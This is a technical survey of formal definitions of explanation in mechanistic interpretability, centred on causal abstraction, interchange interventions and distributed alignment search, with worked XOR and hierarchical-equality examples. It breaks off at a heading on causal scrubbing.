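# Formal models of what it means to explain a neural network

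## What a formal account of explanation must contain

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple arithmetic steps. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts, example by example, until the outputs are mostly right. The designers choose the training procedure and the data, but they do not write, and usually do not know, the method by which the finished network translates a sentence or adds two numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that method, which can be strange. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock). The network had learned a procedure based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person might.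 Researchers understood the procedure only in retrospect.

Researchers can measure everything inside a neural network and still not understand how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that observations of a network are exact, experiments repeat perfectly, and a researcher can alter any internal number at any moment. They compare this to a physicist who knew every particle and force in the universe and could move each atom at will. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, note that in an obvious sense we already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, in the form of vectors and weights. Those facts don't explain the principles at work, so more measurement won't be enough. The field also needs a definition of what counts as an explanation and a way to check whether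 a proposed explanation meets it.

### The parts of a network

The smallest part of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons that work in parallel form a layer, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. A stack of such layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

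Modern language models use a larger design, the transformer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token the transformer carries along a list of $d$ numbers. Layers add to this running list instead of overwriting it, and researchers call it the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out a normalisation step, as

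$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The stream at any depth is the encoded input plus everything the components have written so far, which lets a researcher ask what one component contributed.

The term $\mathrm{Attn}$ stands for attention, the only part of this design that moves information between tokens. An attention module contains several heads. Each head computes three short vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the stream. The MLP then works on each token separately.

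Sharkey and colleagues review the evidence that neurons, heads and layers are not the natural units of explanation. Single neurons and heads are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to span several layers. Researchers therefore speak of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and may use. To call something a feature, Barez and colleagues ask for evidence that the activation pattern predicts the property and that changing the pattern changes the related behaviour. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation, with components or features as nodes, that is claimed to produce a given behaviour.

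Two hypotheses about features come up often. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode features as directions or linear subspaces of activation space, so that the projection $\phi^\top h(x)$ measures how strongly the feature with direction $\phi$ is present on input $x$. The strong version covers all concepts, and the weak version covers only some. Barez and colleagues list enough counterexamples that the hypothesis is best treated as a useful approximation. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent or compute more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions.

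### Which level the explanation belongs to

The vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system can be studied at three levels. Davies and Khakzar (2024) apply these levels to neural networks in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. The computational level describes the system's goal as a mapping from inputs to outputs. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and what steps lead from one to the other. The implementation level describes the physical or software medium in which those steps happen.

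Modular addition shows the difference between the levels. At the computational level, the network outputs the sum with wrap-around, which anyone can check from its inputs and outputs. At the implementation level, it multiplies certain matrices on certain chips, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that people formally know essentially everything about this level. Interpretability aims at the algorithmic level between them, for example to find out whether the network carries digits or combines waves, which people can't read directly from the outputs or the raw weights.

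One can fill the middle level trivially, though. Davies and Khakzar observe that, without some notion of interpretation, one can only call the activation vectors the "representations" and the network's ordinary run from input to output the "algorithm". These labels are correct but unhelpful, so a formal account should exclude this answer.

### Two networks that compute the same thing

Exclusive or (XOR) takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are two hand-made networks that compute it, each with two hidden neurons (neurons between input and output).

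The counting network has hidden activations $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, and returns $h_1 - 2h_2$. The difference network has $g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ and $g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, and returns $g_1 + g_2$.

| Input $(a,b)$ | Counting network $(h_1,h_2)$ | Output | Difference network $(g_1,g_2)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | 0 | (0,0) | 0 |
| (0,1) | (1,0) | 1 | (0,1) | 1 |
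| (1,0) | (1,0) | 1 | (1,0) | 1 |
| (1,1) | (2,1) | 0 | (0,0) | 0 |

The two networks give the same output on every row but compute it differently. The counting network computes "at least one, but not both", and its hidden layer maps (0,1) and (1,0) to the same values. The difference network computes "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and its hidden layer maps (0,0) and (1,1) to the same values.

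These two recipes are not the only ones possible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) enumerated the formulas that compute XOR using only AND, OR and negation, nested at most three deep, and found 56.

The two recipes give the same answers on the four inputs in the table, but they can differ on other inputs. Given (0.5, 0.5), the counting network returns 1 and the difference network returns 0. Someone who knew only that a network "computes XOR" could not have predicted which answer it would give. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own. From here on, "faithfulness" means explanatory faithfulness.

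### Intervening on a network

Checking intermediate steps requires intervening on them. Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of the others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. An intervention replaces the functions for chosen variables with constants and lets the rest of the computation run as usual.

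Activation patching is an intervention that sets an activation to a value taken from another run of the same network. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and stores the activation of interest, then runs it on a base input and overwrites the same activation with the stored value. The later layers continue from the new value, and the experimenter compares the output with that of the unmodified base run. Geiger and colleagues call the general operation an interchange intervention, and it works equally well on symbolic algorithms.

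We can apply this to the two XOR networks, with (0,0) as source and (1,1) as base, and read any output above one half as a 1. In the counting network, patching $h_2$ changes it from 1 to 0, which raises the output from 0 to 2 and flips the answer. In the difference network, the hidden activations are the same for both inputs, so patching either neuron, or both, changes nothing. A single patch therefore distinguishes two networks that agree on all four ordinary inputs.

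The patch shows that $h_2$ matters on that input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress that showing a component matters is different from showing what it does, since the same effect can fit several accounts of the component's role. They advise stating the operation first and then deriving predictions from it. If $h_2$ computes AND, then patching it from (1,1) into (0,1) should turn the answer from 1 to 0, and patching it from (1,0) into (0,1) should change nothing. Both predictions hold.

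Interventions are harder to interpret in real networks than in this one. Hu and colleagues cite work in which patching results depended on how the input was corrupted and how the output was measured. They also cite evidence that when researchers disable attention heads, later components partly compensate, by amounts that vary across inputs. They draw a parallel with zebra finches, which stop singing properly when a certain brain region is suddenly silenced but recover after a permanent lesion to it. The measured effect of an intervention always includes the response of everything downstream as well as the component's own contribution.

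### Five parts, and no agreed definition

Researchers have not settled what a mechanistic explanation is, though much work depends on the idea. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report that the mechanistic interpretability community does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", though they point to causal abstraction as a recent proposal. They say many researchers work on the assumption that activations hold the values of internal variables, layers combine these variables in circuits, and the circuits together carry out algorithms that a person could follow. They also list a precise definition of "feature" as an open problem. The word "mechanistic" is itself used loosely. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the example of probing, which trains a small classifier to read some property off a network's activations.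 The technique long predates the field, but people now often classify it as mechanistic.

The definitions also differ in what they require. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to be causal, falsifiable and true to what happens inside the model, whether or not they are useful. The two requirements will often coincide, as they did for the input (0.5, 0.5), but they don't have to.

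Still, any formal account has to supply five things, and the XOR networks are enough to see why.

A formal account of explanation needs a model of the network that specifies which variables and functions the explanation is judged against. Hidden neurons are adequate variables for a network that computes XOR, but the choice is contentious for a language model because its neurons can be polysemantic.

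A formal account of explanation needs a language for writing explanations, such as logical formulas or programs. "At least one, but not both" is a sentence in such a language.

A formal account needs a correspondence between the network and the algorithm that is meant to explain it. Méloux and colleagues divide an explanation into a "what", which is the algorithm, and a "where", which is a mapping from the states of the network to the states of the algorithm. In the counting network, $h_1$ can be 0, 1 or 2, while "at least one" can only be true or false. The mapping therefore sends 0 to false and both 1 and 2 to true, so by design it discards the difference between 1 and 2.

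A formal account also needs a test of whether the network and the explanation agree under that correspondence. A pass-or-fail result is too crude for most purposes because explanations vary in quality and completeness, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Researchers are therefore interested in scores and tolerances.

The last part is a penalty for complicated explanations. It is necessary because a verbatim copy of the network passes any test of agreement perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a compressed zip file doesn't obviously give more understanding than the original, so the penalty can't depend on length alone. It must measure complexity relative to a language that people can read.

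Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer one framework with all five. They separate a network's wiring from the functions that fill it, and translate both into human-readable terms. The explanation assigned to the wiring must agree with the one read off from the behaviour. For the test and the cost they use description length, the number of bits needed to state an explanation and use it:

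$$L(\text{network}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{network} \mid \text{explanation}).$$

The last term is the number of bits still needed to correct the explanation so that it reproduces the network. Gauderis and colleagues fix how much error the user will tolerate and then look for the least complex explanation within that limit, rather than simply minimising the sum. They concede that complexity depends on the reader, so they replace it with a quantity that a computer can measure.

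Other accounts focus on particular parts. RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, provides a language for writing explanations. Compiled transformers, whose weights are constructed from a known program, provide cases where the right explanation is known in advance. Theories of superposition revise the model of the network, replacing neurons with overlapping directions. In work on proofs, an explanation is good if it helps to give a short proof of a bound on how well the network performs. In mechanistic estimation, the test is to estimate the network's average behaviour from its weights, without running it on sampled inputs. Complexity theory also considers the computing time needed to find an explanation. Tests that rely on interventions differ in which activations they replace, and with what. Causal abstraction writes both the network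 and the algorithm as causal models, joins them with an alignment map, and checks whether matching interventions have matching effects. Its usual score doesn't account for the explanation's complexity.

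## Causal abstraction: matching a network to an algorithm by intervention

Patching the XOR networks relied on the informal idea that if a network works the way an algorithm does, changing a part of the network should have the same effect as changing the matching part of the algorithm. Causal abstraction turns this idea into a definition.

Causal abstraction is older than its use on neural networks. Researchers have also used it to replace many small interacting variables with a few large ones when describing weather patterns and human brains. Philosophers have worked on the related problem of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts an early answer, that it is enough to map the system's states onto the computation's states so that the transitions match. Many philosophers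 came to find this too permissive, and David Chalmers proposed that the system must also divide into parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to specify what "mirror" means.

Their example is a task called hierarchical equality, which psychologists have long used to test reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, and the correct output is the truth value of $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$. So (A,A,B,B) is true because both pairs are equal, (A,B,C,D) is true because both are unequal, and (A,B,C,C) is false because only the right pair is equal. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. The question is whether a given network does the same.

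### The definition

In the causal models introduced earlier, each variable also has a range of possible values, and the function that computes it is called its mechanism. The models are deterministic, so if no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, running the model forward from its inputs gives every variable exactly one value. Together, these values are the model's solution, $\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{M})$.

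The algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ for hierarchical equality has seven variables: four inputs, left equality $E_1$, right equality $E_2$, and the output. Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a network $\mathcal{L}$ for the task that is small enough to check by hand. It has thirteen variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output. Give the letters A to F the numbers 1 to 6. The first hidden layer is

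$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4),\quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3).$$

The sum $l = h_1 + h_2$ is therefore the distance between the left objects, and $r = h_3 + h_4$ is the distance between the right objects. The second hidden layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(l-r)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(r-l)$, $l$ and $r$, and the output neuron combines them:

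$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|l - r| - 0.99\,l - 0.99\,r\big).$$

The network's answer is "true" if $y = 0$ and "false" if $y > 0$. If exactly one distance is zero, a remainder of one hundredth of the other distance survives and the answer is "false". Otherwise the 0.99 terms cancel everything. (The printed weight matrix has the two 0.99s as positive numbers, which looks like a misprint. The network solves the task only if they are negative, as they are in a larger version that Geiger and colleagues built.)

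A hard intervention sets variables to constants, as the interventions on the XOR networks do. The symbol $\mathcal{M}_i$ stands for the model $\mathcal{M}$ after the intervention $i$.

Two maps connect the network to the algorithm. The map $\tau$ takes a complete setting of the network's variables to a complete setting of the algorithm's variables. The map $\omega$ takes an intervention on the network to an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention $i$ in the domain of $\omega$,

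$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network, run it, and abstract the result. On the right side, we abstract the intervention, apply it to the algorithm, and run the algorithm. The two results must be equal. Barez and colleagues express this condition by saying that the interventions commute. The equation covers all of the algorithm's variables, including the intermediate ones, so it is stricter than the scores that researchers use in practice.

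### What the network has to do to pass

Suppose the base input is (A,A,B,C) and the source input is (D,E,F,F). The correct answer to both is "false", because in each case one pair is equal and the other is not. In the algorithm, copying left equality from source to base changes $E_1$ from true to false. $E_2$ stays false, so the two agree and the output becomes "true". The matching intervention in the network copies $h_1$ and $h_2$ from source to base.

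| Run | $(h_1,h_2,h_3,h_4)$ | $l$ | $r$ | $y$ | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A,A,B,C) | (0,0,0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | false | false |
| Source (D,E,F,F) | (0,1,0,0) | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | false | false |
| Base with $h_1,h_2$ from source | (0,1,0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | true | true |

This pair of inputs is a demanding test because the network must give an answer that it gives on neither input alone. The answer would be "false" if the two neurons had no effect, and also if they carried the source's final answer. For the network to answer "true", the copied activations must encode whether the left pair is equal and nothing about the right pair, and the later layers must combine this value with the base's value for the right pair as they normally would.

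Copying $h_1$ alone changes nothing, since it is 0 in both runs. Copying $h_2$ alone happens to work here, but it fails with (E,D,F,F) as the source, because the difference is then in $h_1$. Left equality therefore corresponds to both neurons together.

### Constructive abstraction

Constructive abstraction restricts the maps $\tau$ and $\omega$, which could otherwise be very odd, by building both from an alignment between groups of neurons and variables of the algorithm. Each variable $X$ of the algorithm gets its own group of network variables $\Pi_X$. The groups don't overlap, and a leftover group holds the network variables the algorithm ignores. A function $\pi_X$ maps the values of $\Pi_X$ to a value of $X$. Applying all these functions gives $\tau$, and $\omega$ covers interventions that set whole groups.

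In the example, $\{h_1,h_2\}$ is the group for $E_1$, $\{h_3,h_4\}$ is the group for $E_2$, and the second hidden layer is left over. The function for $E_1$ sends $(0,0)$ to true and any pair with exactly one positive entry to false. It should be undefined on pairs like $(1,1)$, which no input produces. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the function as a check that the two neurons are equal, which, taken literally, would send $(1,1)$ to true. But if the neurons are set to $(1,1)$ while the right-hand objects match, then $y = 2 - 1.98 = 0.02$ and the network outputs "false", whereas the algorithm outputs "true" when both pairs are equal. This illustrates why, as they note, constructive abstraction concerns only interventions that stay within what happens in the model on its inputs.

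Geiger and colleagues therefore construct the functions by running both models. For each input, they record the activations of a group and the value of the matching variable in the algorithm, and they map the activations to that value. Activations that no input produces are left unmapped. Interchange interventions have a special place in the theory because they only use activations that some input produces, so each one has a counterpart in the algorithm. The construction fails when two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the matching variable, and the algorithm is then not an abstraction of the network under that alignment. This happens, for example, if one tries to match "at least one of the bits is 1" to the hidden layer of the difference network for XOR, where (0,0) and (1,1) produce the same activations.

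Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment is equivalent to three operations in sequence:

- **Marginalisation** removes variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. Here it removes the second hidden layer, so that $y$ becomes a function of the first.
- **Variable merge** turns each group into a single variable. Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ become one variable whose values are pairs of numbers.
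- **Value merge** treats different values as the same. Here $(0,1)$, $(0,4)$ and $(3,0)$ all become "false".

They connect value merge to a puzzle from the philosophy of causation. Suppose a bird pecks at anything red, and someone shows it a crimson target. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. "Red" is the right level of detail for explaining this bird's behavior, as "unequal" is for this network's.

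The value merge allows the output to depend on whether $l$ and $r$ are zero, but not on how large they are. The network meets this condition when the inputs are the six letters, but not when they can be any numbers. If $l = 300$ and $r = 1$, then $|l-r| = 299$, the 0.99 terms remove only 297.99, and the network answers "false" to two unequal pairs. This happens whenever one distance is more than 199 times the other. So the algorithm abstracts this network only on a particular set of inputs, and anyone who claims an abstraction has to state which inputs they mean.

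With few enough inputs, one can check every case. Geiger and colleagues did this for their larger handmade network, which takes four objects drawn from three shapes. There are $3^4 = 81$ inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources (one for each equality). Their code confirmed that the equation holds for all of them.

### When neurons are the wrong variables

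The handmade network is convenient because left equality has two neurons to itself. Training has no reason to produce such a tidy arrangement. Suppose instead that a layer has two neurons which store the equality bits $e_1$ and $e_2$ (1 for equal, 0 for unequal) after rotating them by 20 degrees:

$$n_1 = e_1\cos 20^\circ - e_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad n_2 = e_1\sin 20^\circ + e_2\cos 20^\circ.$$

The later layers undo the rotation, and the network answers "true" if the two recovered numbers differ by less than one half. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use the same rotation to make the point with a network that computes AND. For the two inputs from before, the results are:

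| Run | $(n_1,n_2)$ | Recovered bits | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A,A,B,C) | (0.94, 0.34) | (1, 0) | false | false |
| Source (D,E,F,F) | (−0.34, 0.94) | (0, 1) | false | false |
| Copy $n_1$ from source | (−0.34, 0.34) | (−0.20, 0.44) | false | true |
| Copy $n_2$ from source | (0.94, 0.94) | (1.20, 0.56) | false | true |
| Copy both | (−0.34, 0.94) | (0, 1) | false | true |
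| Undo rotation, copy first bit, rotate again | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | true | true |

Every choice of neurons fails, even though the algorithm is right and the network does compute the two equalities and compare them. The alignment is wrong because each neuron carries a mixture of both bits, so copying a neuron copies some of the right-hand information along with the left. The last row shows the fix, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues call a distributed interchange intervention. It changes to coordinates in which each variable has its own axis, makes the swap there, and changes back.

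Any invertible function can be used in place of the rotation. Applying one to a model gives what Geiger and colleagues call a bijective translation, which they prove is always an exact transformation of the original. The new description can be converted back into the old one. For a trained network, the full procedure is therefore to re-express the activations with an alignment map and then check whether the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the re-expressed network.

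The swap in the last row changes both neurons by amounts that depend on their current values, so it isn't a hard intervention on any neuron. To allow for this, Geiger and colleagues widen the notion of intervention to include any operation that turns a model's old mechanisms into new ones. Most such operations don't behave like setting a variable, where the second value replaces the first. Flipping a bit twice, for example, restores its original value. So they admit only families of operations that share two properties with hard interventions. Operations on different targets can be applied in any order, and a later operation on the same target overrides the earlier one. They call features that can be set in this way modular. Such features needn't be directions in activation space. The decimal digits of a whole number qualify, because one can set the tens digit without changing the units,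 though no rotation would isolate it.

### Distributed alignment search

In the example we knew the angle, but for a trained network we have to find it. Before 2023, researchers mostly searched by brute force through hand-picked groups of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns the alignment map by gradient descent.

1. Train the network on the task and freeze its weights. Write down the algorithm, which also stays fixed.
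2. Use the algorithm to generate training examples. Each has a base input, one or more source inputs, the variable to swap, and the output that the algorithm gives after the swap. For (A,A,B,C), (D,E,F,F) and left equality, this label is "true".
3. Choose a layer, with $d$ activations, and a number $k$ of dimensions for the variable. Start from some orthogonal $d \times d$ matrix $R$, meaning one that can rotate or reflect vectors but not stretch them. Its inverse is its transpose $R^\top$.
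4. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer, which gives activation vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$. Multiply both by $R$, overwrite the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, and multiply by the inverse. If $P$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and $I-P$ keeps the rest, the new activation vector is
$$h_{\text{new}} = R^\top\big((I-P)\,R\,h_b + P\,R\,h_s\big).$$
5. Let the remaining layers run on from $h_{\text{new}}$. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is large if the network gave a low probability to the algorithm's label, and adjust $R$ to reduce it. Only $R$ changes.
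6. Measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on a set $D$ of pairs that played no part in fitting $R$:
$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{network's output after the swap} = \text{algorithm's output after the swap}\big].$$

If there are several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates and can take its value from a different source input. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the rate at which the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

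Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on hierarchical equality with a three-layer ReLU network, which they trained on 1.92 million examples until it made no errors, even on objects it hadn't seen. Each object was a random vector, and layers had 16 or 32 neurons. They compared three algorithms that all solve the task. One computes both equalities, one computes only the left equality and leaves the rest to the final step, and one stores only the identity of the first object. The scores below are the best for each algorithm, and chance is 0.50.

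| Algorithm | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Brute-force search, layer 1 | Nearest neuron alignment, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The two algorithms that score well are compatible, since marginalising right equality out of one gives the other. The important contrast is with object identity, which scores near chance everywhere. By its first layer, the network had computed the equalities and no longer represented the objects' identities as separate items that could be swapped. By the third layer, it no longer represented the two equalities separately either, presumably because it had combined them.

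These scores are the best of three random seeds, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues report them on the training pairs, although they also built 19,200 test pairs. I doubt overfitting inflated them much, because an orthogonal $16\times16$ matrix has only 120 degrees of freedom and they fitted it to 640,000 examples. The comparison with neurons is less reliable, because the brute-force search tried only windows of adjacent neurons. The "nearest neuron alignment", made by rounding the learned rotation to whole neurons, scored 0.73, against 0.60 for the search. So the search must have missed better groupings, and the best possible score for individual neurons is unknown. A full search would have taken an estimated $6\times10^8$ seconds, or about 19 years.

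Their second experiment shows that even a perfect IIA leaves room for doubt about what a variable is. They took BERT, an early transformer language model, and fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same with "car", and a negation reverses the direction. The algorithm has one variable for the relation between the two words and one for the presence of negation. At layer 9 the IIA was 1.00. They then ran DAS again inside the subspace for the word relation, to look for the identity of a single word, and got 0.97 to 0.98. What looked like a stored relation was closer to a container holding two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. The same check on left equality gave 0.50 to 0.51, so that variable didn't come apart. (Overfitting is a more serious concern for BERT. An orthogonal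 matrix on its 768 dimensions has about 295,000 degrees of freedom, and there were at most 24,000 training examples.)

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested whether DAS could produce good scores for networks that had learned nothing. They ran it on untrained networks with random weights, which answered at chance. IIA didn't rise in small networks, but it did once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, since a big enough random layer contains many accidental mechanisms for DAS to find. They find these results reassuring, which seems fair for the small networks in the table but less so for very wide ones.

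Later work has changed the details of the method more than its principle. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to the language model Alpaca. Its version, Boundless DAS, removes the need to guess $k$ by learning a mask with values between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each rotated coordinate comes from the source. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, learns only the $k$ directions it needs instead of a full $d\times d$ matrix. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) formulates DAS for any learnable invertible function and sets aside an extra subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

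Nonlinear maps may be needed because a network may not store its variables along straight directions. Geiger and colleagues would allow them where rotations fail, because they want the theory to stay neutral about the linear representation hypothesis. But a theorem shows that the test is close to trivial if the maps are unrestricted.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Trained networks rarely satisfy the exact condition, so researchers need to measure how nearly they do. Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction by replacing the equals sign with a number:

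$$\mathbb{S}_{\,i \sim \mathbb{P}}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big].$$

The user of this formula chooses a measure $\mathrm{Sim}$ of how similar two states of the algorithm are, a probability distribution $\mathbb{P}$ over interventions, and a statistic $\mathbb{S}$ such as the average. For IIA, $\mathrm{Sim}$ is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{S}$ is the average. Other common measures, such as the change in the probability of the right answer, fit the same formula.

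These choices can change the IIA a great deal. Suppose someone wrongly matches left equality with the single neuron $n_1$ in the rotated layer. The swap still gives the right answer in fourteen of the sixteen combinations of the base's two bits with the source's two bits. If all sixteen are equally common, the IIA is 0.875. Drawing the letters at random from the six makes equal pairs rare and raises the IIA to 0.96. The two failures are the combination of (A,A,B,C) with (D,E,F,F) and its mirror image, so a test set made only of such pairs would give 0. Replacing the average with the worst case, as an earlier definition of approximate abstraction does, also gives 0. An IIA of 0.96 is hard to interpret without knowing which pairs were tested, which is a good reason to balance the test set, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues did for the two output labels.

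Geiger and colleagues think there is no single correct measure. For safety, one might need an explanation to be perfectly faithful on some inputs and care less about others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the results for individual pairs, rather than IIA as a single summary, to divide the inputs into a region where the explanation holds up under swaps and a region where it doesn't. They then look for what distinguishes the two. For the rotated layer, this would identify the cases in which base and source disagree on both bits.

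### Other methods as special cases

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) distinguishes two strands in this research. One is causal abstraction, which led to IIA. The other began with causal mediation analysis, and activation patching and related methods build on the same logic. The central claim of Geiger and colleagues' paper (journal version 2025) is that the second strand and much else are special cases of the first. Activation patching is already an interchange intervention, while mediation analysis and ablation take more work to express in terms of causal abstraction.

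**Mediation analysis** measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a chosen component $Z$. Write $Y(x)$ for the output on input $x$, and $Y(x';\, Z \leftarrow x)$ for the output on $x'$ when $Z$ keeps the value it has on $x$. Then changing the input from $x$ to $x'$ has

$$\text{total effect } Y(x') - Y(x), \qquad \text{indirect effect } Y(x') - Y(x';\, Z \leftarrow x).$$

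If the two are equal, $Z$ completely mediates the change. Causal abstraction expresses this by grouping all the inputs into one variable $X$, the component's neurons into $Z$ and the outputs into $Y$, and marginalising everything else. The result is a three-variable abstraction of the network. If $Y$ depends only on $Z$ in that model, forming the chain $X \to Z \to Y$, the component completely mediates every change of input.

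In the handmade network, let $Z$ be the pair $h_1, h_2$. Changing the input from (A,A,B,C) to (D,E,B,C) lowers $y$ from 0.01 to 0. If we hold $Z$ at its old value during this change, $y$ stays at 0.01, so the indirect effect through $Z$ equals the total effect of −0.01 and mediation is complete. Changing (A,A,B,C) to (A,A,F,F) also has a total effect of −0.01, but its indirect effect through $Z$ is 0, because the right-hand objects act through $h_3$ and $h_4$. The full input, $Z$ and the output therefore form a chain only if $Z$ is expanded to include all four neurons of the layer.

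**Ablation** means overwriting a component with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average, and observing what goes wrong. Barez and colleagues treat ablation as the test of whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and patching as the test of whether it is sufficient. The matching high-level model again has three variables: the input $X$, the output $Y$, and a switch $Z$ that is 1 if the component has been ablated. The mechanism for $Y$ gives the network's normal answer if $Z = 0$ and the degraded answer that the researcher predicts if $Z = 1$. The map $\tau$ sets $Z$ to 0 exactly when the component has its normal activation for the input, and $\omega$ sends the ablation to the intervention $Z \leftarrow 1$. This model is an exact transformation of the network if and only if the ablated network behaves as predicted.

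If we replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ by their averages over random letters, both about 0.97, the distance $l$ is always about 1.94. The network then behaves as if the left pair were unequal, and it answers "true" whenever the right pair is unequal. If we take that as the predicted behaviour, the condition holds. If we replace the two neurons by zero instead, the network behaves as if the left pair were equal, and it answers "true" whenever the right pair is equal. Two standard ablations of the same component thus have opposite results. Both show that the component matters, but neither identifies it as left equality. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that an ablation can show whether the network uses a concept but not how, because the high-level model has no variable for the concept.

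They treat the search for circuits similarly, using a binary variable for whether the connections outside the circuit are cut, and they fit causal scrubbing into the same three-variable model.

Sparse autoencoders fit this framework less exactly. A sparse autoencoder is a pair of small networks, an encoder that turns an activation vector into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and a decoder that turns the list back into activations. If the reconstruction were perfect, the pair would be a bijective translation and the features would be candidates for alignment with an algorithm's variables. In practice, the reconstruction always has some error, so the translation is only approximate. Researchers also still have to find out which features correspond to which variables, because the autoencoder is trained without reference to the algorithm.

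Steering is the method that fits causal abstraction least comfortably. It adds a fixed vector to a network's activations to push its outputs towards, for example, a more polite tone. Geiger and colleagues include it by letting $\omega$ cover steering interventions in place of interchange interventions. They explain that this is a real change because a successful interchange analysis gives some control over the network, but control doesn't imply a successful analysis. Steering can move activations to values that no input would produce. It can even alter activations that have the same value on every input, which an interchange intervention would never change. Researchers can therefore learn from steering how to control a network's reasoning without learning what that reasoning is.

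## Other formal tests, and hypotheses on which they disagree

An interchange intervention tests a predicted change, such as the answer flipping when a researcher copies left equality from one input into another. An explanation also predicts which changes should make no difference. If two neurons carry only left equality, replacing their activations with those from any other input that has the same left equality should not change the answer. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the explanation allows in a single run, and measures how much of its performance the network keeps.

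### Causal scrubbing step by step

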